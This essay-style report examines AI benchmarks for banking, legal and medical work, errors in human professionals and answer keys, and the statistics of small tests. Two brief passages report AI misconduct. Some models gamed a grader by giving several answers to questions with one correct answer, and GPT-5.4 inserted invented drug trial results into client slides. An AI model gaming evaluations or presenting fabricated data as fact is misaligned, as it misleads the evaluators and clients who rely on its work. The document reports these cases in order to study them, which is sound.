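Investment banking tasks require longer deliverables. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) used input from 502 current and former bankers to build 100 tasks that junior bankers routinely do, such as modelling a merger in Excel or preparing slides for a client. The tasks took human bankers five hours on average and up to 21 hours. They have an average of 150 grading criteria each, weighted by importance, and an automated grader applies these about as consistently as a second banker would.

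GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models, with a weighted score of 58%. Separately, 21 bankers gave 172 ratings to work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none rated a deliverable as ready to send to a superior without changes. Lau and colleagues chose 80% as the score that roughly corresponded to needing only light edits. GPT-5.4 scored at least 80% on 16% of tasks, and did so in all three attempts on 13% of tasks. On 2% of tasks, it met every criterion that the bankers considered critical.

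Lau and colleagues note that a draft can fall short of a client's standard and still be a useful starting point. They also asked the bankers whether they would work from the model's output or start from scratch. The zero therefore means that the models couldn't be trusted with the whole job, but it doesn't show that their drafts were worthless. The models did better when the request spelled out banking conventions and the expected layout, which bankers don't normally need to explain to each other.

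These models date from April 2026 or earlier. A second Mercor benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (2026), covers banking, consulting and corporate law and has more recent results. When it appeared in January, the best model fully completed 24.0% of tasks on a single try. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68.6% by September. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, completing 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. Part of the rise since January came from revising the tasks so that each had one clear answer.

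The tasks are also much smaller. Lau and colleagues report that the original benchmark's banking tasks took people 1.4 hours on average, only 17% required a file, and most had fewer than three criteria. A model with an 88% chance of meeting each criterion would complete 68% of tasks with three independent criteria, but only 2% of tasks with 30. So a model that scores 68.6% here could still complete very few longer tasks perfectly.

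Bennett and colleagues also found that some models scored higher by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The old grader checked only whether the correct answer appeared, so a model that listed three figures had three chances to be right. A client who received three valuations with no indication of which to use would still have to choose between them, which is the banker's job. The new grader gives no credit for such responses, and this lowered some older models' scores on the main measure by more than 20%.

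### Legal documents and the cost of a hallucination

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has built a benchmark from documents that lawyers produce. Artificial Analysis runs it on 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 practice areas. In an example from the public set, the model reads the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy and reports which ones restrict a change of control or a transfer to another party.

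Three language models grade each deliverable against the rubric. A separate check compares the deliverable with the source documents to find hallucinations. The task gets no credit if the check finds a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor hallucinations don't affect the score.

| Model and reasoning setting | Score with full marks and no material hallucination | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
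|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (medium) | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the top 15, so it would rank first on that measure alone. But it also averaged more than 1.5 material hallucinations per task, about fifty times the rate of Astra for Law. Grading with a rubric gives a document credit for containing the right points and can easily miss a false statement in another paragraph.

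Astra for Law, by contrast, averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so at most about 3 tasks in 100 can contain one, yet it lost 79% of the available credit. Nearly all of that loss must have come from missed criteria. Some of those criteria will concern facts, so its work may still contain other factual errors. The hallucination check also compares the work only with the documents supplied, so it might not catch a misstatement of the law. Still, a lawyer reviewing this model's work should probably spend more time looking for missing points than for invented ones, while with Muse Spark she would need to look hard for both.

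Strong factual recall doesn't seem to prevent material hallucinations. Fable 5.2 leads the AA-Omniscience memory test, but it averaged three material hallucinations for every four legal tasks.

At least three organisations run Harvey's benchmark, and their results differ. Fable 5 led the first version from Artificial Analysis, which had no hallucination check, with 14.2%. Mercor ranks Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.4%, but Artificial Analysis has no Gemini model in its top 15. Vals AI uses another set-up and warns that its results are not comparable with those from Artificial Analysis. A vendor that advertises a score on "Harvey's benchmark" should say who ran it, which version they used and how hallucinations affected the score.

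### Medical answers and medical records

HealthBench, from OpenAI, has 5,000 health conversations, which graders mark against rubrics written by physicians. A newer test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks that clinicians might bring to a model, covering patient care, documentation and medical research. In Mercor's independent run of the newer test, GPT-6 Astra leads with 64.5%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 64.4%.

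That result can't be compared directly with scores on the original HealthBench, where OpenAI's o3, a much older model, scored 59.8% and GPT-4o scored 32.0%. The two tests contain different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much medical answers have improved. Older results from OpenAI show that scores can vary widely even between versions of the same test. GPT-4o scored 0% on a version limited to hard conversations, while every model tested scored above 82% on a version that physicians had agreed on more closely.

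Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes a claims professional who has the notes of 150 medical visits and must work out what happened, in what order, and what it means for the claim. Wisedocs, a vendor in this field, created a benchmark of questions about such records, and Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* reports independent results on the harder ones. A response passes if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record.

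Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, 43.9%. The separate scores for accuracy and completeness explain why the best rate isn't higher. GPT-6.2 Sol is the most accurate model, at 98.9%, but its pass rate is no higher than 41.7%, the joint second-best figure. If only about 1% of its responses contradict the record, more than half must be incomplete.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the opposite weakness. Its responses are complete 64.8% of the time, the highest rate of any model, but only 41.7% pass. The 23-point difference must come from responses that are complete but contradict the record somewhere. Reviewers of two models with similar pass rates could therefore need to look for quite different problems, mainly omissions in one and contradictions in the other.

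Both medical tests grade written answers to prepared questions, and the records test covers insurance and claims work more than treatment. Neither measures whether users would understand the answers, whether patients would follow the advice, or whether doctors would notice mistakes and easily correct them. A model's score could therefore overstate or understate how well it would work in practice.

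### A test by people who do the work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. They judge the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, with an average of 65%.

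*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. An organisation that used general benchmarks to choose between them would have missed that gap.

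On research tasks, the models' weaknesses were mostly in judgement. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that a model would be a poor reviewer of its own drafts.

This is one organisation's work, and none of it is law, medicine or accounting. But the graders produce this kind of work themselves, so they knew what a good result looked like, much as a law firm partner does when judging a junior's memo.

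### Which failures are false statements?

*BankerToolBench* has the most detailed record of how these failures arise. Lau and colleagues used a language model to find the first clear mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed attempts. They then grouped the mistakes with help from human reviewers:

| First clear mistake | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or formulas | 41% | A merger model with fixed numbers where the formulas should be |
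| Poor reasoning | 27% | $75 million of cost savings added to revenue |
| Giving up on a search | 18% | A bond comparison based on one of five filings |
| Invented data | 13% | Made-up trial results for a drug |

The drug example is the clearest case of hallucination. GPT-5.4 noted that it needed a better source for the drug, searched for company filings and found none. It still put precise trial results into the slides, and a banker in a hurry would have little reason to doubt them.

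Two of the faults would not have given the client false information. Changing the purchase price in the merger model wouldn't have updated anything, so the model would have been useless to a banker even if every number had been correct. In another task, a slide deck used Netflix's red where the bank's style required blue.

The other two categories are harder to separate from truth. Adding cost savings to revenue is a mistake of judgement, but it gives the client a false revenue figure. The bond comparison may have been correct about its one filing and still misled a reader who assumed the search was complete.

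The 13% covers only failures in which invention was the first clear mistake. A deliverable with a broken formula followed by an invented figure would fall into the first category, so the 13% isn't the share of deliverables that contained something false. The share of failures in which invention came first ranged from 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 25.3% for Opus 4.5.

A fiduciary is also responsible for many faults that aren't false statements, as Jerome Lewis was for the pensions he left out. Leaving out a warning can also hurt a patient. But a measure of how often models say false things should count such faults separately, because a lower hallucination rate won't fix an incomplete report or a spreadsheet without formulas.

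### Comparing the fields

The headline scores don't show which profession's work is hardest for models. The leading score is 71.5% in accounting and 20.8% in law, but the accounting score is the average share of criteria met, while the legal score counts only tasks where the model met every criterion. The share of criteria met in law is 94%. That still doesn't show that legal work is easier, because different experts wrote the criteria and Mercor deliberately chose difficult accounting tasks.

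A fairer comparison would use one test design in every field, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* comes closest to that. Before the September revision, the best scores were 67.9% in corporate law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. The lower banking score is consistent with the trouble models had with financial spreadsheets in *BankerToolBench*, though the three sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.

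The best model also changes from one field to another. Gemini 4 Argon leads in accounting, an OpenAI model leads Artificial Analysis's legal test, and Fable 5.2 leads on medical records. A firm that chose Fable for its medical results and then had it review contracts would be using the model ranked thirteenth on the legal leaderboard. Any verdict on whether a model is good enough for fiduciary work has to specify the task and whether someone will check the result before the client relies on it.

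## How often are human professionals and answer keys wrong?

Requiring perfection would disqualify human professionals too. Reviewers found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of cases in one group of seriously ill hospital patients. In an undercover investigation, 17 of 19 American tax preparers calculated the wrong refund. The experts who write and mark tests for language models also make mistakes, which account for a growing share of recorded errors as models improve.

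### Doctors, tax preparers, auditors and lawyers

In 2014 Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated that about 5% of US adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. Like the standard for lawyers in *Smith v. Lewis*, their definition excluded unavoidable mistakes, counting only cases where the evidence available at the time should have led to a correct or earlier diagnosis.

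The rate of diagnostic error is higher among patients who fared badly. In 2024 Andrew Auerbach and colleagues had physicians review the records of 2,428 adults who had died in hospital or been moved to intensive care, and the physicians found diagnostic errors in 23% of them. The rate also varies by disease. David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that American doctors initially miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 62% of spinal abscesses, which are rare infections.

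The tax figure comes from a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress. Its staff posed as taxpayers at 19 preparers' offices in one city. The errors ranged from a refund $52 too small to one $3,718 too large. In 12 visits the preparer left out income, such as cash tips, that did not appear on an employer's form, and some of those omissions may have been deliberate favours to the client. The sample is tiny, and most states let anyone prepare returns for money, so the figure is weak evidence of how often qualified accountants make mistakes.

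The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, found that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. The figure was 20% for the four largest US firms. The companies' accounts may still have been correct, so the fault was closer to Jerome Lewis's failure to do the research than to a wrong answer.

The most direct comparison between people and models is a Vals AI study from October 2025. It gave lawyers and four AI products, including ChatGPT, the same legal research questions. The lawyers could use ordinary research tools but not generative AI. The lawyers scored 69% and the AI products 74–78% on a scale that combined accuracy, the quality of the sources cited and whether the answer was fit to send to a client.

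| Work examined | What counted against the professional | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient care of US adults | A missed chance to diagnose correctly or in time | About 5% of adults a year |
| Hospital patients who died or moved to intensive care | A missed or delayed diagnosis | 23% of patients |
| Undercover visits to tax preparers | A wrong refund | 17 of 19 visits |
| Company audits inspected in 2024 | An opinion signed without enough evidence | 39% of audits |
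| Answers to legal research questions | Lost marks for accuracy, sources or presentation | 31% of the marks |

None of these rates is comparable to a benchmark score. A tax return contains dozens of entries, and one wrong entry makes the refund wrong, whereas AA-Omniscience grades each short answer separately. A year of a patient's care may also involve many judgements. The hospital researchers picked patients for whom something had gone badly, and benchmark designers pick questions that are hard for models. Of the five, only the Vals AI comparison gave people and models the same work and graded it the same way, but its score is not an error rate.

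### Should people be the yardstick?

Models should be judged against people mainly because a client who doesn't use a model will usually rely on a person, or on nobody. If a model misreads 3% of contracts and the available lawyers misread 6%, rejecting the model for making errors leaves the client worse off. The law also judges professionals against their peers and doesn't require them to be perfect.

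One objection is that a model's errors are harder to predict than a professional's. A licensing exam tests only a small part of a doctor's knowledge, and it works because someone who can answer the hard questions can nearly always answer the easy ones. Models can solve hard problems and still fail easy ones. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra solved 49 using search and coding tools. Without tools, the same model made at least one error in 16 tries on about 17% of the task families in *Humanity's First Exam*, which most people find easy. A supervisor who knows where a junior lawyer is weak can check those parts of the work, but she has less idea which parts of a model's work to check.

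Errors can also repeat across many clients at once. Suppose 100 lawyers each advise 100 clients on the same new rule, and each lawyer has an independent 5% chance of misreading it. About five lawyers will misread it, and about 500 of the 10,000 clients will get bad advice. Suppose instead that all 10,000 clients ask one model, which has the same 5% chance of misreading the rule and gives everyone the same answer. The average number of misled clients is still 500, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. Clients who compare answers won't detect the error, because the answers agree. But a developer can correct the model once for everybody, while the five lawyers have to discover their mistakes separately.

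Liability is the third difficulty. A client can sue a negligent lawyer, who usually carries insurance, and a regulator can stop the lawyer from practising. The consumer terms that Greenwood surveyed leave most of the risk of a wrong answer with the user. These terms aren't evidence of how accurate a model is, and they matter less when a professional signs the work and takes responsibility for it. The useful comparison is then between the same lawyer's work with and without the model.

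These objections show that matching the human error rate isn't enough. But a buyer still needs to know that rate to judge whether a 3% error rate is alarming or an improvement.

### Mistakes in the key

People also write the answer keys for benchmarks. The tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* need no expertise, so their answers should have been easy to get right. After dropping tasks that too few people could solve, Kelly and colleagues audited the remaining 251 task families and removed 115, or 46%. The faults included ambiguous wording or pictures, variants that changed the task, wrong reference answers, and prompts that caused automated grading errors. Wrong answers were only one of these faults, and a fault in the original prompt was enough to remove the whole family, so the 46% is not the share of wrong keys.

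The way the researchers chose their prompts probably raised that share. They kept a prompt only if at least one model had failed it, and a model will almost always be marked wrong on a question whose key is wrong. Suppose someone writes 1,000 questions and gets 30 of the keys wrong, and a model can answer 95% of the 970 sound questions. It fails about 49 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones. If the author keeps only the failures, about 38% of the resulting test is faulty, up from 3% of the original questions. With a model that can answer 99% of the sound questions, the share rises to about 75%. Questions filtered with a better model therefore need more careful checking.

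Chandra and colleagues avoided this filter by accepting problems whether or not agents could solve them, but their keys still contained errors. GPT-6 Astra missed one problem in the final marking, but they had first marked it wrong on several more. They checked those problems with the physicists who had supplied them and found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. Every corrected solution matched Astra's. They later found two prompts that left a convention unstated, and changed the marking to accept the alternatives. In a set of 50 problems, each key that wrongly rejects a correct answer lowers the model's score by two percentage points.

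Exams for human students have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of models' statistical reasoning, found two wrong keys in a 25-question multiple-choice high-school exam. One of them named three sampling methods incorrectly. The researchers found no errors in two other exams, but they reviewed only questions where at most one model's answer matched the key, so they would have missed a wrong key that several models agreed with.

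Careful construction can lower the error rate. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, two reviewers approved 149 of 150 sampled items, a fault rate of about 0.7%. However, they assumed that the underlying facts were correct and checked only whether each item followed the intended design. *VeRA* (2026) generates mathematics questions from templates and uses a program to calculate each answer. Experts checked 209 of these questions and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, or 2% after allowing for questions that share an answer program. When the researchers made questions harder, about a quarter of 2,299 candidates failed the first audit, though most of those passed after repair.

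### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-documented case. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from condensed-matter physics to Biblical Hebrew. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, rejected questions that leading models could answer. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. The organisers therefore rewarded people for questions that the models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key reliably meets that test because correct answers to it are marked wrong.

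The organisers also paid the public to report mistakes until March 2025 and removed the errors that people correctly flagged, but many remained. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, later compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full.

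Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole exam. Using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final decision by their own experts, they sorted the questions as follows:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as they stood | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% overstates how many answers were wrong, because the researchers also looked for faults in the wording and worked solutions, and a flawed solution can end in the right answer. "Uncertain" often means that nobody with the right expertise was available. Eight models scored 7–10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30–40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so they have an interest in how models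 score on such tests. However, they have published the revised questions for others to check.

On 17 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released HLE-Rolling, a new version of Humanity's Last Exam. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, it includes a year of corrections from internal checks and outside experts, and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve set. It is meant to give researchers a test to use once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. Corrections should raise scores and harder questions should lower them, so we can't tell from a model's change in score between the versions how many keys were wrong. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions.

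The top model scores 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points, on Scale's leaderboard for the original exam. That margin is the sampling error expected with 2,500 questions. It doesn't account for faulty answer keys, which could have an effect several times as large.

### Whose error was it?

The most detailed attempt to separate models' errors from everyone else's comes from Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Physicists, mostly at Yale, examined questions in their own fields from six physics benchmarks and assigned each apparent failure by GPT-5.6 Sol to one of three causes:

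| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Marking error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | Not known | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Not known | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases, or 6%, were the model's fault, but the share among all its recorded errors could be higher. For the first four benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. This favored faulty questions, because the model is marked wrong on them every time, whereas it often makes real mistakes on only some attempts.

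For the last two benchmarks, they reviewed the questions regardless of how the model had done, which better shows how common faults are. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 in CritPt. Many of the faults were missing assumptions. One CritPt question was about the energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two standard conventions applied, and the answers differ by a factor of four. A legal question about a filing deadline would have the same defect if it didn't name the state.

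After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, mostly because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The number of correct answers fell too, from about 96 to about 91. The audit also didn't recheck answers that had been marked correct, so it could find answer keys that had unfairly lowered the model's score but not ones that had unfairly raised it. The rise from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark is more convincing because experts repaired the faulty questions and dropped only one.

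Such errors can change models' ranking as well as their scores. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was last of three leading models before the audit, 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, and narrowly first afterwards. The audit covered the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which favours that model and may explain part of the change.

### Mistakes in marking

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong even when the key is right. In one PHYBench problem about a rope around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the key gave it as √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the benchmark's software compared how they were written and awarded zero. Most of the apparent errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics were of this type.

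Language models handle such cases better, and most newer benchmarks use them as graders. In *BankerToolBench*, the test of junior bankers' work, Lau and colleagues found that their automated grader's verdicts were 88.2% accurate when compared with bankers' verdicts. Two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. Since many criteria are simple to pass or fail by luck, they also reported Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

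κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader had 88.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.76, which together imply chance agreement of about 51%. A kappa of 0.76 means the grader achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance. The bankers' kappas with each other ranged from 0.69 to 0.82.

Agreeing with the bankers as often as they agree with each other is a modest standard, though. If two bankers make independent mistakes at the same rate, 84.6% agreement means each is wrong on about 8% of criteria. Scores varied by a standard deviation of only 0.4% when the automated grading was repeated, but that doesn't rule out mistakes the grader makes every time.

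How much grader errors matter depends on the scoring. In an average over 150 criteria, undeserved passes and failures partly cancel out, but when a deliverable needs full marks, one undeserved failure is enough to fail it. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, and these errors are independent, a flawless deliverable with 150 criteria will get full marks only 22% of the time. Grader errors could therefore account for some of the very low all-or-nothing scores on professional work.

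Marking is more reliable for short, simple answers. Kelly and colleagues had a second model, from a different company, review the answers that their grader had rejected. The second model flagged 3% of the rejected answers, or about 0.3% of all answers, as possibly correct. They reported no similar review of accepted answers. Better marking can raise scores without any change in the models. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed a slight rise in its index scores in August to more robust grading.

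### What a 3% fault rate hides

Let a be a model's true accuracy and f the share of correct answers that a test rejects because of a faulty key or bad marking. If the test never accepts a wrong answer, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − f)

With f at 3%, even a perfect model scores 97%. On 1,000 questions, three very different models would look like this:

| True accuracy | Real errors | Correct answers rejected | Apparent errors | Measured accuracy |
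|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 40 | 96.0% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 30 | 31 | 96.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 30 | 97.0% |

The first model makes ten times as many real errors as the second, which would matter a great deal to a firm that answers thousands of questions a month, but on the test it appears to make about 30% more. If the faults affect each model's answers at random, each count of apparent errors typically varies by five or six from test to test, so a difference of nine could easily be due to chance.

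When both models face the same wrong keys, the rejections they share cancel out, so a large enough test can still show which model is better. Working out how accurate either model is requires knowing f, the share of keys that are wrong. For example, a measured accuracy of 96% could come from a perfect model on a test with 4% wrong keys, a 99% accurate model with 3% wrong keys, or a 98% accurate model with 2% wrong keys.

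Faulty answer keys already affect current results. Gemini 4 Argon answers about half of the AA-Omniscience questions and is marked wrong on about 2% of all questions. If 1% of the keys were faulty, they could account for about a quarter of its apparent errors.

A model can also gain marks by repeating a mistake in the answer key. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that scores 99% must have given some of those wrong answers, perhaps because it learned the same error as the expert who wrote the key or because it saw the key in training.

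## What can a small test prove?

A small test can prove that a model makes a certain kind of mistake, but it gives little information about how often. One confident false answer refutes the claim that a model never errs. It doesn't give an error rate, because the same answer could come from a model that is wrong once in ten questions or once in a million. It also doesn't show that no model can meet a professional standard, since that standard allows some errors and one model's mistake is poor evidence about another model.

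People often draw these larger conclusions anyway. Some testers give each model a single task and then announce that every model failed. Others conclude from one error-free answer that models can avoid hallucination. Simple arithmetic shows how much such results can prove.

### From failures to a failure rate

Suppose a firm picks five questions at random from the kind it cares about, and a model fails all five. A model with a 55% failure rate would fail all five about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05, and a model with a lower rate would do so less often. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is above about 55%. The 95% means that this method gives a false bound at most one time in 20. Five failures out of five are strong evidence of a bad model, but the model could still get nearly half of such questions right.

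A model can get a perfect score on a small test and still have a high error rate. A model that is wrong 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 20 random questions without an error. A perfect score on 20 questions therefore doesn't rule out an error rate as high as about 14%, which few clients would accept from a lawyer.

If a model fails all of n random trials, the 95% lower confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.05^(1/n). If it fails none, the 95% upper confidence bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n except in very small tests.

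| Random trials | Failure rate if the model fails all of them | Failure rate if it fails none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 5% | Below 95% |
| 5 | Above 55% | Below 45% |
| 20 | Above 86% | Below 14% |
| 100 | Above 97% | Below 3% |
| 299 | Above 99% | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 99.9% | Below 0.1% |

Showing that a model is 99% reliable takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. If the model fails once, showing 99% takes 473 trials instead of 299. Even a model that is right 99.9% of the time has about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 299 trials, and so of failing the 99% test.

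These bounds hold only for the kind of question in the sample. If a model fails five questions about voter registration deadlines in Michigan and correctly answers 299 about contract law, neither result measures its accuracy on the other subject.

### Why 600 questions may count as 200

The table also assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty questions might be five questions, each worded four ways. If the model always gets all four wordings of a question right or all four wrong, the firm has in effect run only five trials, and a perfect score leaves an error rate of up to 45% possible instead of 14%.

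Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on real benchmarks by calculating the standard error in two ways. The standard error is the typical gap between a test score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. One calculation treated every question as independent, and the other allowed for related groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the second standard error was 3.05 times as large as the first. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so DROP was only as informative as about 1,030 independent questions. MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, was as informative as about 710 independent questions rather than 2,500. On a third test the correction was only 10%, so the effect depends on how closely the questions in a group resemble each other.

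Anthropic's *election safeguards update* describes a test with over 200 prompts about the US midterms, each in three variations, for a total of over 600. The test measured how often two Claude models searched the web (92% and 95% of the time), not how accurate their answers were. If a similar test of accuracy found no errors in 600 independent questions, we could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.5%. If the three variations of each prompt always passed or failed together, the test would have only 200 independent questions, and the bound would be 1.5%.

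Repeating a question helps less than adding a new one. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times halves it, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Some repetition is still worthwhile because two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations.

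### How testers choose the questions and the conditions

If a tester asks a model 50 questions and posts only the five it failed, readers see the same evidence as if the tester had asked only five and the model had failed them all. The model's failure rate could be as low as about 4% in the first case, but it is probably above 55% in the second. Readers can tell the difference only if the tester reports every attempt.

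Deliberate filtering has a similar effect. A benchmark that drops easy questions, as AA-Omniscience does, is better at separating strong models but overstates how often they fail on everyday work. If the filter keeps only questions that one model failed, it also disadvantages that model relative to other models.

Instructions can also cause errors. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and responds "I don't know" to the other 15. If the prompt forbids "I don't know" and the model follows that instruction, its share of wrong answers could rise from 5% to 20%, even though the model itself hasn't changed. It will also fail any question that has no answer, such as what the capital of an invented country is. This test is fair for a firm whose own software instructs the model always to answer, but for anyone else it only measures how the model performs under a bad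 instruction.

Results also depend on the version of the product and its settings. A free chatbot may run a weaker model than the paid version, and last year's model may be much worse than this year's. Switching search off makes sense in a test of memory, but a lawyer who always uses search needs a test that includes it.

### Tests that every model failed

*Benchmarked 5 Frontier AI Models on Governance & Alignment* reports that the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok all failed a test in March 2026. The test was a single prompt asking for a 1,000-word essay on whether AI is eliminating human jobs. TRUE-10, a scoring system the tester had built, gave each essay 20 out of 100 for truthfulness, below the minimum of 70.

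An essay needs cited sources, numerical evidence and procedures for oversight to score well on TRUE-10, but the prompt didn't ask for any of these. The test shows that these chatbots didn't include them in an opinion essay when nobody asked. A score of 20 doesn't mean that 80% of the essay was false, or even that any of it was. All five models received the same mark for truthfulness, which suggests that the mark reflects the assignment more than the models. Running the test again with a prompt that asks for sources would show how much of the problem remains.

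A result based on a broad definition of failure can be misread even when the sample is large. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Both results are poor, but someone who read only the first could think that nine in ten answers were false.

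In *The Epistemic Crisis*, LiahSteer (2025) reports that all five chatbot platforms tested over two days in December 2025 failed. The tester, working mainly in Spanish, told each chatbot that a celebrity and the tester's grandmother had died, then said that the grandmother had been a genius at finding Amazon coupons. According to LiahSteer, chatbots denied the celebrity's death, which news outlets had reported in February, and elaborated on the story about the grandmother. LiahSteer concludes that grief causes "complete failure of fact-checking capabilities" and that all work done with the help of language models from 2023 to 2025 needs rechecking.

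The test covered five platforms but used only one scenario, so the results can't show how often the same chatbots fail in other conversations, let alone in scientific work. LiahSteer also doesn't describe a neutral version of the test, in which a user asks about the celebrity without mentioning grief. A model that finished training before February and didn't search might have denied the death to any user, whether or not they mentioned grief. And a chatbot can't check whether a stranger's grandmother was good with coupons, so believing the user about that isn't a failure of fact-checking.

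Claude seemed to behave differently in its first conversation, but LiahSteer counted it as a failure after a second one. A tester who keeps retesting each successful model until it fails will eventually get five failures out of five with any imperfect models. Denying a well-reported death is still a serious error. A better test of the grief explanation would ask about 50 recent deaths, each with and without a grieving user.

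The next test had more questions and a sensible way of choosing them. EncorEstate Plans, which sells estate-planning software to advisers, asked four free chatbots the 46 questions its customers ask most often. The company's staff graded the answers from A to F, and PLANADVISER reported the results in *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams*. All four chatbots gave some incorrect or incomplete answers, but their results varied widely. Claude got an A or B on 69% of the questions and an F on 4%. Google AI Mode came last, with a D or F on 61%.

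Google AI Mode answered only 19 of the 46 questions, however, and each of the 27 missing answers counted as an F. Its 61% share of D's and F's amounts to 28 questions, so it seems that only one of the answers it gave earned a D or F. ChatGPT left out 17 answers and, by the same calculation, got a D or F on 5 of the 29 it gave. The chatbots apparently received all the questions at once, because PLANADVISER reports that two of them answered in the original order and the other two rearranged the questions by theme. The worst results may therefore show mainly that free chatbots don't finish a long list of questions. A client who asked one question at a time might have gotten very different results.

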